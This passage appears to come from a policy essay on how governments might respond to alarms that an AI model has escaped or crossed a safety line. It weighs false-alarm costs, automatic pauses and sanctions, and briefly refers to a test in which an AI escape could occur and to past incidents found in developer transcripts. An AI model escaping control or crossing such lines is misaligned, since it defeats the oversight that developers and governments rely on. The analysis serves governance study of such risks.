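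Whether to act automatically depends mostly on how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. If C is that harm, H is the harm prevented by acting on a real alarm, and p is the probability that an alarm is real, acting is worthwhile on average when p is greater than C/(C + H). For example, if ending a test run wastes $1,000 of work and letting a real escape continue would do $1 million of damage, it makes sense to end the run when there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real. If bombing a data centre by mistake could do as much harm as the danger it was meant to prevent, the attacker should be more than 50% sure that the alarm is real. In the earlier example of a test that raised about seven alarms, of which five were false, an alarm has a 27% chance of being real, which is easily enough to justify ending the run but not enough to justify the bombing.

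Writing about nuclear deterrence, Iklé himself warned that "insistence on speed leaves insufficient time for double-checking" (quoted in Krepon 2011). If a government automated a threat of sabotage, nobody would have time to discover that the alarm was a misconfigured test. Several of the summer's incidents began with that kind of mistake.

Automatic penalties could also make crossings harder to find. AISI and Anthropic searched their own records and published embarrassing results, and Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. They might have searched less thoroughly if every discovery had led to a fine or a long shutdown. One remedy is to make the automatic response a precaution, such as a pause and a duty to report, and reserve heavy penalties for developers who conceal an incident. A severe automatic response also gives everyone it binds a reason to raise the threshold beforehand,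 or to argue afterwards that the case falls outside it.

States could combine the two approaches by making the first response automatic and requiring a decision to end it. A developer whose model crossed a line would have to pause at once, and could resume only when an independent body agreed. If that body was slow or divided, the pause would continue. This would answer much of Iklé's objection in a country whose government was willing to enforce the pause. It would work less well between great powers. Russia and China refused to recognise the return of sanctions on Iran, calling it invalid, and in an AI agreement the United States or China might be both the accused and one of the countries expected to enforce the penalty.
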